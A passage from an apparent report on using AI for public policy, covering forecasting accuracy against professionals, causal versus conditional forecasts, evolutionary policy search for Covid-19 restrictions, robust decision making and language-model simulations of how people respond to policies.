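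The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. Between January and April 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the team of the ten best bots scored −1.25 against the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03.

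Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bots' score rose to −0.26 in the summer, far too close to zero to show whether the bots or the professionals were better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse, scoring −12.08.

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months. They are also much faster and cheaper. De Neufville (2026) estimates in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete.

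These averages cover sport and company results as well as politics, and AI's accuracy varies from question to question. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tested agents on 287 questions in nine domains, including politics and geopolitics, using only information available before each event. On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%.

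In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested language models on a single war, which began in the Middle East in February 2026, after the models' training had ended. They chose 11 moments in its first days and asked 42 questions with checkable answers, giving the models only news from before each moment. On 27 February, the day before American and Israeli strikes on Iran, GPT-5.4's answer gave considerable weight to reports of progress in talks and said the military build-up might be leverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer said the build-up had become hard to reverse. Overall, the models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on ambiguous politics with many actors, which foreign ministries often have to judge. The study relies mainly on the researchers' own reading of the answers, and newer models have since appeared.

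### Why a good forecast is not yet advice

Suppose a government is considering sanctions against a hostile state. In past crises, war followed sanctions 40% of the time and followed their absence 10% of the time. It might seem that sanctions quadruple the risk of war. But governments may impose sanctions mostly in crises that are already dangerous. Here is a made-up record of 200 crises in which sanctions make no difference at all:

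| | Dangerous crises | Mild crises | All crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sanctions | 40 wars in 80 | 0 wars in 20 | 40 wars in 100 |
| Without sanctions | 10 wars in 20 | 0 wars in 80 | 10 wars in 100 |

Half of the dangerous crises end in war, with or without sanctions. The overall war rate is 40% with sanctions and 10% without only because 80 of the 100 crises with sanctions were dangerous, compared with 20 of the 100 without. The same gap could even appear if sanctions reduced the risk of war. If all 100 crises with sanctions had been dangerous, the same 40 wars would mean that sanctions cut the risk in a dangerous crisis from 50% to 40%.

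A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome if a certain condition holds, such as P(war | sanctions) = 0.4. A causal effect is the difference that a policy itself makes, with the situation beforehand held the same. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, it is

P(war | do(sanctions)) − P(war | do(no sanctions)),

where "do" means that someone sets the policy regardless of how dangerous the crisis is. Half of the 200 crises in the table are dangerous, so each term is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25, and the effect is zero.

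More accurate forecasting would not reveal the mistake, because 40% and 10% are the correct answers to the conditional questions. A forecaster could have an excellent Brier score on these questions and still lead a minister to reject a harmless policy.

Randomised trials give the best evidence of a causal effect, and governments can run them for letters to taxpayers but not for sanctions. To study sanctions, researchers look for cases where something unrelated to the danger decided the policy, such as a vote that failed because two legislators were ill. They can also compare crises that were equally dangerous before the decision, as the table does. That comparison works only if they can measure the danger, but a government may have imposed sanctions because of intelligence that no researcher has seen.

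AI forecasters were weak even at conditional forecasts until recently. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. Experts Alexander consulted thought the AIs had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. They also suggested turning conditional forecasts into causal ones by having the AI make a separate forecast for every combination of relevant circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, too many for people but manageable for a machine. At least one company tries something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

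I would expect two difficulties with that method.

The list of circumstances has to include everything that affects both the choice of policy and the outcome, but leave out the policy's own consequences. If sanctions cause a rival to mobilise, comparing only crises with the same level of mobilisation would hide part of the harm. Most of the 1,024 combinations also have no historical example, so many forecasts would rest on the model's general knowledge.

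Checking causal forecasts is hard because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The institute's researchers are using the strategy game Freeciv, in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch the result. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) is a broadly similar benchmark with questions about simulated worlds. An AI that confuses conditional and causal questions in a game would probably also confuse them in a real crisis. Success in a game is weaker evidence that it would succeed in a crisis, since real countries don't follow fixed rules. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) asks models whether an outcome would have risen, fallen or stayed the same if a real policy had not been adopted.

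### Rare events, long horizons and forecasts that people act on

Leaders worry most about disasters that seldom happen, and the Brier score barely separates good forecasts of these from bad ones. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, a forecaster who says 1% has an expected score of 0.0099, and one who says it is impossible has an expected score of 0.01. Telling them apart would take an enormous number of questions. Forecasters can instead use a logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible if it then happens. They can also forecast more common warning signs, such as troop movements or failed talks. Both help, but someone still has to judge how often the warning signs lead to catastrophe.

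Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. Alexander gives an example from the summer of 2026, when top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. One miss proves little, since 5% events should happen one time in twenty, but he describes underestimates every year.

Long horizons are difficult for a similar reason. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years away, but most of those with known answers are short-term, and Tetlock found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. The best evidence in favour of long-range forecasting comes from *The knowability of the future*, which examined about a million prediction-market contracts with horizons from hours to years. Events that the markets priced at a given probability happened about that often, even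 when little information was available. This is evidence of calibration, but a forecaster can be well calibrated by staying close to the base rate. Pooling many subjects can also hide large differences in calibration between them, according to *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026).

Finally, a forecast can change what it predicts. If a government hears that war is 60% likely and reinforces its border, the war may not happen, and the forecaster will score poorly even though the warning was useful. Or the neighbouring country may see the reinforcements as preparation for an attack and strike first.

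Herbert Simon studied this problem in 1954 for election forecasts that influence voters. He showed that if people's reaction varies continuously with the published figure, at least one figure will still be right after they react. Suppose the chance of war is 60% if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast lowers it by half a point. The accurate forecast then satisfies *p* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*, so *p* = 0.4. But publishing 60% would reduce the chance of war to 30%, so a government that wanted peace would prefer the inaccurate forecast. Forecasters can avoid this conflict by giving leaders a separate forecast for each response, such as 60% if they do nothing and 30% if they reinforce the border. Those forecasts have to be causal, and nobody has yet shown that AI can make causal forecasts reliably.

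## Simulating many options and comparing their trade-offs

In spring 2020 a government could set eight kinds of restriction, from school closures to travel bans, each with three to five levels of severity. That makes 43,200 combinations for a single day, and the government could change the restrictions daily. Advisers can work through only a few combinations by hand. In a multi-option simulation, a computer runs many candidate policies through a model of the world and compares the predicted results. Those predictions have to be causal, like the ones needed to judge sanctions.

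### Predictors and Prescriptors

One well-documented method is evolutionary surrogate-assisted prescription (ESP). Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues (2020), in *From Prediction to Prescription*, applied it to Covid-19 restrictions. Most of them worked at Cognizant, an IT company. ESP uses two models. The Predictor estimates the outcome of taking certain actions in a certain situation:

*P*_d(*C*, *A*) = *O*.

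Here the context *C* is the recent course of the epidemic, the actions *A* are the restrictions, and the outcomes *O* are future cases and the cost of the restrictions. The Prescriptor takes the same context and chooses the actions:

*P*_s(*C*) = *A*.

Developers can train a Predictor on past records, which show what happened after governments acted. They can't train a Prescriptor that way, because no record shows what the best action would have been. ESP searches for good Prescriptors instead, by a process modelled on natural selection:

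1. The program creates 250 Prescriptors, each a small neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights). The weights start out random.
2. Each Prescriptor receives a country's last 21 days of case data and sets that day's restrictions. The Predictor estimates the next day's cases, the Prescriptor sets restrictions again, and so on for 180 simulated days.
3. The program scores each Prescriptor on two averages across 20 countries: daily new cases and the severity of the restrictions.
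4. It keeps the best 6% and breeds new Prescriptors from the best 20%, mixing the weights of two parents and changing some at random.
5. It repeats this for 110 generations, which took about 72 hours on one computer.

The Predictor is called a surrogate because it stands in for the real world, where no government could test thousands of strategies on its citizens.

### The Pareto front

With two goals there is usually no single best Prescriptor. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The policies that nothing dominates form the Pareto front. Here is an invented example that uses the study's severity scale, which runs from 0 to 23:

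| Option | Severity | Predicted daily cases |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at its strictest | 23 | 100 |
| Schools and workplaces closed | 6 | 250 |
| Public transport, public events and travel between regions stopped | 6 | 700 |
| Schools closed | 3 | 600 |
| No restrictions | 0 | 5,000 |

Closing only the schools is better than stopping transport, events and travel, because it leads to fewer cases with milder restrictions. With that second option ruled out, the remaining four form the Pareto front, where having fewer cases always requires stricter restrictions. Closing workplaces as well as schools prevents 350 more cases a day and adds three points of severity. Going from there to the strictest policy prevents only 150 more cases a day and adds another 17 points. A minister can use these figures to compare the policies, but still has to decide whether preventing more cases justifies the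 stricter restrictions.

The front also depends on which goals the designers included. Adding a third goal of keeping children in school would return the option that stops transport, events and travel to the front, because it leads to far fewer cases than the only other option that keeps schools open.

Miikkulainen and colleagues measured severity by adding up the levels of the eight restrictions, as a stand-in for economic cost. Closing every school adds three points, and so does confining people to their homes with minimal exceptions. The score omits lost schooling and children at risk at home, which British ministers also failed to assess. The researchers acknowledge that the measure is approximate and suggest replacing it with indicators such as unemployment and consumer spending.

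### What the Predictor learned from

The data came from a University of Oxford project that recorded cases and restrictions in most countries every day. The Predictor estimates *R*, the ratio of one day's new cases to the previous day's, smoothed over a week. (It is different from the reproduction number.) Leaving aside a correction for people who have already been infected, the formula is

*R* = (1 − *g*(*A*)) × *h*(*r*),

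where *h* is the growth that the last three weeks of the epidemic suggest, and *g*, between 0 and 1, is the share of it that the restrictions remove. If *h* is 1.10 and *g* is 0.15, *R* is 0.935, and daily cases fall by about 60% in two weeks. If *g* is only 0.05, *R* is 1.045 and they rise by about 85%. The designers built in a rule that stricter restrictions can never reduce *g*, which prevented some absurd results.

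The Predictor was trained on data up to 6 May 2020, then tested on the next two weeks in the 20 countries with the most cases. Its forecasts of each country's case total were off by an average of 42%, compared with 64% for a linear model, the best of the simpler methods. This was a respectable result a few months into a new disease, but the search optimised strategies over 180 days, and small errors compound. If the estimate of *R* is 1% too high every day, the forecast of daily cases will be 15% too high after two weeks and about six times too high after 180 days. In practice, errors partly cancel and immunity slows an epidemic, so this calculation shows how errors can grow but doesn't estimate the Predictor's actual error.

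The simulations suggested that closing schools and workplaces mattered most, probably because people spend hours together indoors there. But many countries imposed several restrictions within days of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate. People also stayed at home without being told to. *Evaluation of non-pharmaceutical interventions and optimal strategies for containing the COVID-19 pandemic* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that before vaccines arrived in California, the virus's rate of spread helped predict later changes in visits to non-essential places, but visits did not help predict the rate of spread. If frightened people stay at home just as a government issues orders, a Predictor may attribute the effect of their fear to the orders.

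Miikkulainen and colleagues also ran the system on earlier dates. For the UK on 16 March 2020, one Prescriptor recommended closing schools at once, and the simulation showed far fewer cases, even with no full lockdown. Ministers could not have had this advice at the time, because the Predictor was trained on later data. For Italy, one of the first countries to need a lockdown, the Predictor run on the same date greatly underestimated the cases that would follow the lockdown. Perhaps Italians followed the rules less strictly than people in the other countries, or were older and more susceptible.

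The researchers called the system a proof of concept and warned that it could not yet make reliable recommendations for a particular country. No government was using it.

### The XPRIZE challenge and what governments used

In November 2020 the XPRIZE Foundation launched the *Pandemic Response Challenge*, a $500,000 contest sponsored by Cognizant. It asked teams to predict COVID-19 cases and then to prescribe restrictions. *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise* (Meyerson, Francon and colleagues, 2024) reports that 102 teams from 23 countries took part. The contest covered 235 countries and regions and 12 kinds of measure, including masks, testing and contact tracing. A single region had about 10⁶²⁰ possible 90-day schedules, too many for any computer to check.

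A region can follow only one schedule at a time, so the organisers could not test the prescribed schedules in reality. Instead, they scored every team's Prescriptors with the same standard Predictor. This made the contest fair, but a schedule could win because the Predictor overestimated how well it would work in practice.

Teams from Valencia, Spain, and Ljubljana, Slovenia, won $250,000 each. The Valencian team's work is the best-documented case of a government using an entry. In *Open Data Science to Fight COVID-19*, Lozano, Garibo-i-Orts and colleagues write that they shared their forecasts with the president of the Valencian regional government during the winter 2020–21 wave. They describe the forecasts as very accurate and a valuable input to decisions. But they could not compare their Prescriptor with real outcomes, and they list developing it within the government as future work.

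The team's application for further funding, MIT Solve's *Scaling the ValenciaIA4COVID Pandemic Decision-Support Platform (DSP)*, says its members had worked with the government since March 2020, before the contest existed, and sent it daily reports. Nuria Oliver, who coordinated the team, was the president's commissioner for AI. The team writes that the president regularly relied on its work and cited it when explaining his decisions. It adds that Valencia then had 35 cases per 100,000 people while Madrid had 341. That comparison can't show that the forecasts helped, because the regions differed in many other ways. Applicants for funding also have a reason to present their work favourably.

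The other reported case is Iceland. Young, Francon and colleagues (2023) write in *Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning with Neuroevolution* that results from the contest informed the country's decisions on opening schools in autumn 2021, but they do not explain how. Several of these researchers had also worked on ESP. When the prizes were announced, the trade press was unsure whether anyone would use the winning systems (AI Business' *Spanish team wins AI vs. COVID Xprize*).

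Forecasts reached a head of government, apparently through people he already trusted, but none of these accounts describes a government adopting a schedule that a Prescriptor produced.

### Combining 169 entries

After the contest, Meyerson and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate each of the 169 submitted Prescriptors, then ran an ESP search for 100 generations, starting from these copies instead of from random networks. The search improved on about 75% of the front that the copies had formed. For most of those trade-offs, it found a policy with fewer predicted cases and milder restrictions. Some entries that had scored poorly contributed a lot to the final policies, which is a good argument for collecting ideas widely.

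Meyerson and colleagues also estimate that decision-makers would choose one of the new policies nearly 100% of the time. No decision-makers took part. The estimate assumes that a government has a fixed limit on how severe its restrictions can be and picks the policy with the fewest predicted cases within that limit. The same Predictor guided the search and scored the results. The study therefore provides good evidence that combining experts' entries improves the search, but little evidence about whether the policies would work. Meyerson and colleagues list trials with real users among the remaining steps.

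Experience with the contest led to Project Resilience, a volunteer effort that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has hosted since 2022. It is meant to let experts around the world contribute Predictors and Prescriptors for public problems. It was first applied to land use, to cut carbon emissions while changing as little land as possible. Young and colleagues call this application a proof of concept too, and say it needs finer data before decision-makers can use it.

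### How a search exploits errors in its model

Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good, but the Predictor's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The policy with the highest estimate will seem about 32 points better than it is. With only ten policies, the gap would be about 15 points. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The more options a system tries, the more it is likely to overestimate the one it ranks highest, even if the Predictor is unbiased on average. An evolutionary search can make this worse because it creates new policies from those that score well, including those that score well by mistake.

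Errors also tend to be largest for policies that no one has tried, the kind a search for new ideas is meant to find. In May 2020 few countries had lifted most of their restrictions, and the ESP forecasts were most uncertain for Prescriptors that recommended this. A larger neural network would have fitted the past data better, but that data would still have included few examples of reopening.

In their land-use project, Young and colleagues compared three kinds of Predictor on past data from the whole world. A random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, had the smallest error (0.045 tonnes of carbon per hectare, against 0.050 for a neural network and 0.074 for a linear model). The researchers then tested each one on extreme changes, such as turning a whole area of cropland into forest. Such changes were rare or absent in the random forest's training data, and it predicted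 only small effects for all of them. If the team had chosen by accuracy on past data, they would have picked the Predictor least able to estimate the effects of the large changes in many candidate policies.

The search used the neural network because a detailed carbon simulation was too slow. The network generally agreed with the simulation on whether a change would release or absorb carbon, but it wrongly predicted large releases from places such as the Great Victoria Desert in Australia.

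The best Prescriptors relied heavily on those judgements. One had a better average result than a strong simple rule, but it was better on both goals at only one of 24,204 sites. It had learned to make a few very large changes where they would absorb the most carbon. This could be a real insight about where to plant forests or the result of errors in the Predictor at the chosen sites. The first version also took most of its land from crops, because nobody had made food a goal. When the researchers added a food goal, the search found policies that took less cropland.

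The simulation also cannot show whether a strategy is a good idea or exploits an error in the model. Several ESP Prescriptors closed and reopened schools or workplaces in alternate weeks. Miikkulainen and colleagues called this creative and took it as a hint that partial opening might work. Hardly any country had tried such a schedule by then, so the idea may just as well have come from a quirk in how the Predictor handled rapid changes. *Modeling COVID-19 Nonpharmaceutical Interventions* (Vardavas, Nascimento de Lima and Baker, 2021) provides independent support from a different model. It found that, if everyone complied perfectly, switching restrictions on and off could have matched steady restrictions on health and might have done better on other measures of welfare. Meyerson and colleagues note that Portugal and France later used weekly schedules for a time.

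Several tests can expose these problems before a government relies on the advice:

- Ask the Predictor about extreme policies and compare its answers with a slower, more detailed model, as Young and colleagues did.
- Train it without one country's data and test it on that country. The result for Italy suggests that some Predictors would fail.
- Measure its accuracy over the whole period for which the policy will run. Lozano and colleagues tested their Predictor over 180 days as well as three weeks.
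- Score the winning policies with a second Predictor that the search never used. The first phase of the XPRIZE contest produced many that could have served.

A policy that passes all four could still fail, since every Predictor may have learned from the same misleading records. The last safeguard is to write down what the model predicts, then try the policy on a small scale, in a form the government can reverse. Similarly, in ESP's full method, a government would apply the best Prescriptor, the developers would add the results to the training data, and the search would start again.

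### The AI Economist

People change their behaviour when policy changes. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that this makes patterns in past data a poor guide to new policies. If a government raises the top rate of tax, high earners may work less or find ways to report less income, so a model trained on data from the old rate could overestimate the revenue.

The AI Economist, developed at the software company Salesforce, was an influential attempt to account for how people respond to taxes. Zheng and colleagues published it in 2020 and in revised form in *Science Advances* in 2022. In its small game world, simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. Some are better builders than others, and each learns by trial and error how to earn more without working too hard. A simulated planner learns at the same time, setting tax rates for each income bracket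 and sharing out the revenue equally. It tries to maximize equality multiplied by productivity. Because the workers keep adapting, the planner has to find taxes that still work after they change their behavior.

In the 2020 version, the planner's taxes scored 16% higher on this goal than the best alternative, a well-known tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The simulated workers also learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes, which nobody had programmed. The system found the correct answer in a simpler economy where theory provides one, which is a useful test for any such method.

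The 16% figure comes from a game with a handful of simulated workers. When paid online participants played a version of it, the AI's taxes achieved about the same balance of equality and productivity as the Saez formula, but did better on a measure that gives more weight to the poor. The researchers also chose the goal, which was equality multiplied by productivity. This treats a 10% gain in one as worth the same as a 10% gain in the other, and many voters would give more weight to one or the other.

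Later simulations were larger and used more real data. In 2021 Trott and colleagues, from the same group, fitted a model to American Covid-19 data, with state governments setting restrictions and a federal government paying subsidies. In simulation, the learned policies gave better combined results for health and the economy than what had happened, even when the researchers deliberately misstated infection rates. Trott and colleagues noted that policymakers had not widely adopted such methods. In TaxAI, a simulation of a government and up to 10,000 households that Mi and colleagues released in 2023, learned policies outperformed two traditional methods from economics. Others have since replaced the simulated workers with language models, hoping they will respond more like people.

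### Choosing when nobody agrees on the odds

All the methods so far look for the best policy according to a model, which makes sense if people trust the model. Lempert (2021), of the American research organisation RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how likely different futures are or how actions lead to consequences. Britain's school closures fit this definition because the modellers could not say whether the reproduction number would be above or below one.

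In the usual approach, which Lempert calls "predict then act," experts agree on a forecast and the government chooses the best response to it. If the experts can't agree, people keep arguing about the forecast and never get to discuss the response. In robust decision making, a method Lempert helped develop at RAND, analysts instead start with a proposed policy and look for the futures in which it would fail. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

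RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle of four steps. First, officials and analysts agree on the goals, the options and the main uncertainties. A computer then runs each option through many possible futures, sometimes millions. Next, statistical programs look for what the failures have in common, for example that a plan fails whenever a new variant spreads quickly and vaccination is slow. Finally, the officials compare the trade-offs, revise the options and start again. According to Lempert, analysts have used the method to find weaknesses in the Sacramento region's 2016 transport plan.

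*Reopening California* (Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues, 2021) compared 78 strategies for lifting Covid-19 restrictions in California across many possible futures. Some sensible-looking plans led to both more deaths and more days of restrictions than an alternative plan. Plans that reopened whenever cases fell below a fixed number could do worse than plans whose threshold changed over time. This kind of comparison is easier to trust than a single optimal schedule because it doesn't depend on one forecast being right. It still depends on the model's structure and on the analysts having included the futures that matter.

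Suppose such an analysis leaves a government with three options and three possible futures. The numbers are net benefits, in whatever unit the government has agreed on:

| Option | No new variant | Mild variant | Dangerous variant | Average | Largest regret | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reopen everything now | 12 | 5 | −5 | **4.0** | 7 | −5 |
| B: reopen in stages | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3.7 | **5** | 0 |
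| C: wait for vaccines | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 10 | **2** |

If the three futures are equally likely, A has the best average. C has the best worst case, because it yields 2 whatever happens. An option's regret in a given future is how much less it yields than the best option for that future. If no new variant appears, B yields 7 and A, the best option, yields 12, so B's regret is 5. Its regrets in the other two futures are 1 and 2. B's largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for A and 10 for C, so a government that wants to minimize its largest regret would choose B.

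Each rule suits some situations. Averages make sense for a government that makes many similar decisions, because good and bad luck should roughly even out. The worst case matters more when a bad result would be irreversible. Regret compares a decision with what would have been best in hindsight, much as a public inquiry does when it judges ministers. The nine numbers from the simulation don't determine which rule the government should use.

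It can show how much the disagreement about odds matters. Suppose the other two futures stay equally likely as the chance of a dangerous variant changes. A has the best average when that chance is below 37.5%, B from there to about 64%, and C above that. Two experts who put the chance at 10% and 30% would both favour A if they judged by averages, so they would not need to settle their disagreement. Experts who put it at 33% and 40% would favour different policies, despite their much closer forecasts.

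An official who draws up the list of options can also affect the recommendation by adding or removing an option that nobody would have chosen. Removing C from the table makes B's 0 the best result in the dangerous future, so A's largest regret falls from 7 to 5. A and B are then tied, although the results for both are the same as before.

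## Simulating how people would respond to a policy

A policy's effects depend on how people respond to it. For example, closing schools slows an epidemic less if parents share childcare with three other families. Agent-based models account for such reactions by simulating individual people and adding up what they do.

### Written rules and written profiles

In a classical agent-based model, the modeller writes the rules that the simulated people follow. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Households from two groups live on a grid, and a household moves if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. Schelling found that the groups separate sharply even when each household has only a mild preference for its own group. The model showed that segregation can arise without strong prejudice, but it didn't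 forecast what would happen in any city. Anyone who doubts the result can change the threshold and run the model again.

But the modeller has to know which rules matter, and reactions to an announcement are hard to reduce to a threshold. Newer models use a language model to simulate these reactions. It receives a person's profile and a situation, and writes what that person would do. Its answer can depend on the tone of a minister's statement or on a rumour without anyone programming a rule for either, but nobody can inspect the rule behind the answer.

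### One simulated round

Suppose a government wants to know how many parents would leave their children with grandparents if schools closed.

1. Developers write profiles from census or survey data. One describes a bus driver of 34, a single parent with two young children, whose mother lives nearby.
2. Each agent receives the announcement that schools will close on Monday for three months, and a question about childcare.
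3. The language model answers for each agent. It gives a 70% chance that the bus driver will ask her mother.
4. The agents see some of one another's messages. A neighbour writes that his father is in hospital with the virus, and the bus driver's figure falls to 50%.
5. The program combines the answers. If the average is 10% among parents who can work from home and 50% among the other 40% of parents, the overall figure is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26%.

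Developers may then calibrate the result against real behaviour. If the true share under earlier policies was typically half the simulated share plus five percentage points, a simulated share of 26% becomes an estimate of 18%. To estimate the effect of the closure itself, they run the round again without the announcement and subtract the second result from the first.

Many simulations question the agents more than once. *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents* (2026) asked 514 agents in each of 16 rounds whether they would vote for a party that supported phasing out combustion engines. Each round represented a quarter of a year, and after the first, the agents saw the latest results for their state and the country before they answered.

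It isn't clear that the interaction step improves predictions. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, had models predict which groups an AI policy would affect and whether each would gain or lose. One model that considered all 34 groups at once was more accurate than separate agents for each group, and letting the agents talk did not consistently improve accuracy. In another test, agents adopted a proposed action 5.8% of the time without hearing about it from a partner, and 35.5% of the time after the partner's full persuasive pitch. When the action was merely listed as an option, they adopted it 40.5% of the time, so the pitch may have done little more than remind them of the action. The models were old, and another language model had extracted the correct answers for the 34 groups from expert analyses.

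### From a stadium to seven elections

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of work with five members of a university's emergency preparedness team. The first prototype simulated 100 students reacting online to a lockdown message. The team members doubted its value because much of the real conversation happens on private channels, so they had nothing to compare the simulation with. The project moved on to simulating a stadium evacuation during the annual graduation ceremony, an event the researchers could watch.

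The officials were good at spotting what each version lacked. One asked about people with disabilities, and another pointed out that graduates would look for their families, which nobody had mentioned in the first interviews. At the real ceremony in May 2025, the worst congestion formed near the families' seats, and the researchers rebuilt the simulation with 13,000 agents, including families. A language model chose each agent's destination and what it told others, while ordinary rules controlled how it moved through the crowd.

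The simulated crowd now left in about 20 minutes on a normal day, as the real one did. In simulated severe weather, opening an unused exit let 80% of the agents leave in 23% less time, while moving the volunteer coordinators made little difference. The university began reviewing whether opening the exit was feasible. It also adopted new guidance for coordinators and separate procedures for different emergencies.

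Li and colleagues compared only the simulated routine exit with a real ceremony, and they had rebuilt the simulation after watching that ceremony, so the match was not an independent test. They observed no real emergency and did not measure whether the new procedures make anyone safer. The result for the routine exit is probably the most reliable because it depends heavily on the stadium's layout. How people would react to a bomb warning is much less certain, because simulating a calm crowd realistically is weak evidence that the simulation can predict how frightened people would behave.

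Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), from the consultancy PwC, tested a simulated population against more data in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*. They created ten profiles to represent the United Arab Emirates and asked a language model how likely each person was to go to work, shop or stay at home under the Covid-19 restrictions of a given date. They calibrated the answers on a year of Google's data on people's movements and tested them on later dates. The table compares the typical error, in percentage points, with that of a standard statistical model.

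| Type of place | Statistical model | Digital twin |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 70.5 | **7.6** |
| Shops and recreation | 23.2 | **14.4** |
| Parks | 28.1 | **18.9** |
| Groceries and pharmacies | **28.3** | 45.7 |
| Transit stations | **38.7** | 52.6 |
| Homes | **6.1** | 15.4 |
| Average | 32.5 | **25.8** |
| Average without workplaces | **24.9** | 29.4 |

Koaik and colleagues report an overall improvement of about 21%, but all of it comes from workplaces, where the statistical model failed badly. When workplaces are excluded, the twin does worse than the statistical model. The test covered only ten dates, and the language model came out years after the pandemic, so it may have learned from its training data how people had behaved.

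The twin also estimated how many people would have stayed at home under other policies. For 15 April 2020, its estimates were 93% under the actual restrictions, 73% under looser ones and 95% under the strictest. The researchers checked only that these figures looked plausible, as invented figures also would if they rose with strictness. They acknowledge that this check does not establish a causal effect.

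*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite short stories about harms from AI in the media, such as political manipulation, as if certain measures were in force. A model then rates how severe and widespread the harm is in each version, and a search algorithm looks for combinations of measures that reduce it at low cost and with public support. The method uses no simulated citizens. On 18 test stories, the model's ratings correlated well with those of 109 Americans (0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected).

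This is good evidence that the model can rate stories as people do. But whether a measure would reduce manipulation depends on how voters and companies react to it, and the model invented those reactions when it rewrote the story. Barnett and colleagues state that they measure perceived rather than actual harm reduction and have not tried the method with policymakers.

*PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) simulated elections in seven countries and compared them with the real results. In two countries, Germany and Japan, the best model correctly identified the party that won the most seats. In four countries, the correlation between its ranking of the parties and the real ranking was above 0.6. However, the simulated voters were given the parties' vote shares from the previous election, so a fair test would compare the simulation's accuracy with that of simply repeating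 the last result.

The same project put 100 fictional bills through simulated parliaments, but the researchers could compare the results only with theories from political science. Party discipline had the largest effect, and removing it changed the outcome of 29% of the bills. The direction of the effect varied by language model. With one, discipline increased the share of bills that became law by 20 percentage points, and with another it reduced that share by 12. A government that used only one model would not learn that the result depended on which model it chose.

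### Matching answers and predicting change

Developers often defend a simulation by showing that it reproduces survey answers. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) cites an example in which researchers built agents from interviews with 1,052 people. The agents matched those people's answers to a long-running American survey 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later.

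Policy questions are about change, though. Suppose support for a measure is 40%, and an information campaign would raise it to 50%. A simulation that gives 42% before the campaign and 48% after is within two points both times, but it puts the campaign's effect at 6 points instead of 10. A simulation that gives 55% and 65% is wrong by 15 points both times but gets the effect exactly right.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested three language models on data from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries answered questions about climate change, most of them after one of 11 attempts to influence them. The models matched individual answers almost as well as standard regressions did, but their errors in estimating the effects of those attempts were about twice as large as the regressions' errors. Across countries,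 accuracy on answers barely correlated with accuracy on effects (0.10). When the researchers chose the prompt that best matched people's answers, the estimates of the effects became less accurate in eight of nine cases.

Behaviour was the hardest to predict. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with taking action (0.11). In one model's simulated answers, the correlation was 0.39, and it reached 0.75 with a different prompt. The simulated people's actions matched their beliefs far more closely than real people's did, which is a serious fault in a tool for predicting whether people will obey a rule they say they support.

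The best evidence on the other side is *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments with 469 measured effects. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, including those from studies that were not public when its training data ended. They were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. However, GPT-4 consistently overestimated the size of the effects and did less well on a second set of very large studies.

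These findings are compatible, because a model can be good at telling which of ten messages will persuade more Americans in a survey but poor at estimating by how much, or at predicting what people in 62 countries will do. The three models that Li and Ji tested were small and cheap, so newer ones may do better. For now, officials could reasonably use a simulation to choose which three of ten leaflets to test on real people. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) similarly recommends limiting claims to the rough size of effects.

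Both sets of researchers could check the models because experimenters had randomly assigned people to different conditions. A government that closes every school can't observe what would have happened if they had stayed open, so it has to judge a model's predictions about the closure by how well the model predicts the results of experiments. That is weak evidence when the policy is much larger or more unusual than anything in the experiments.

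### Too little variety

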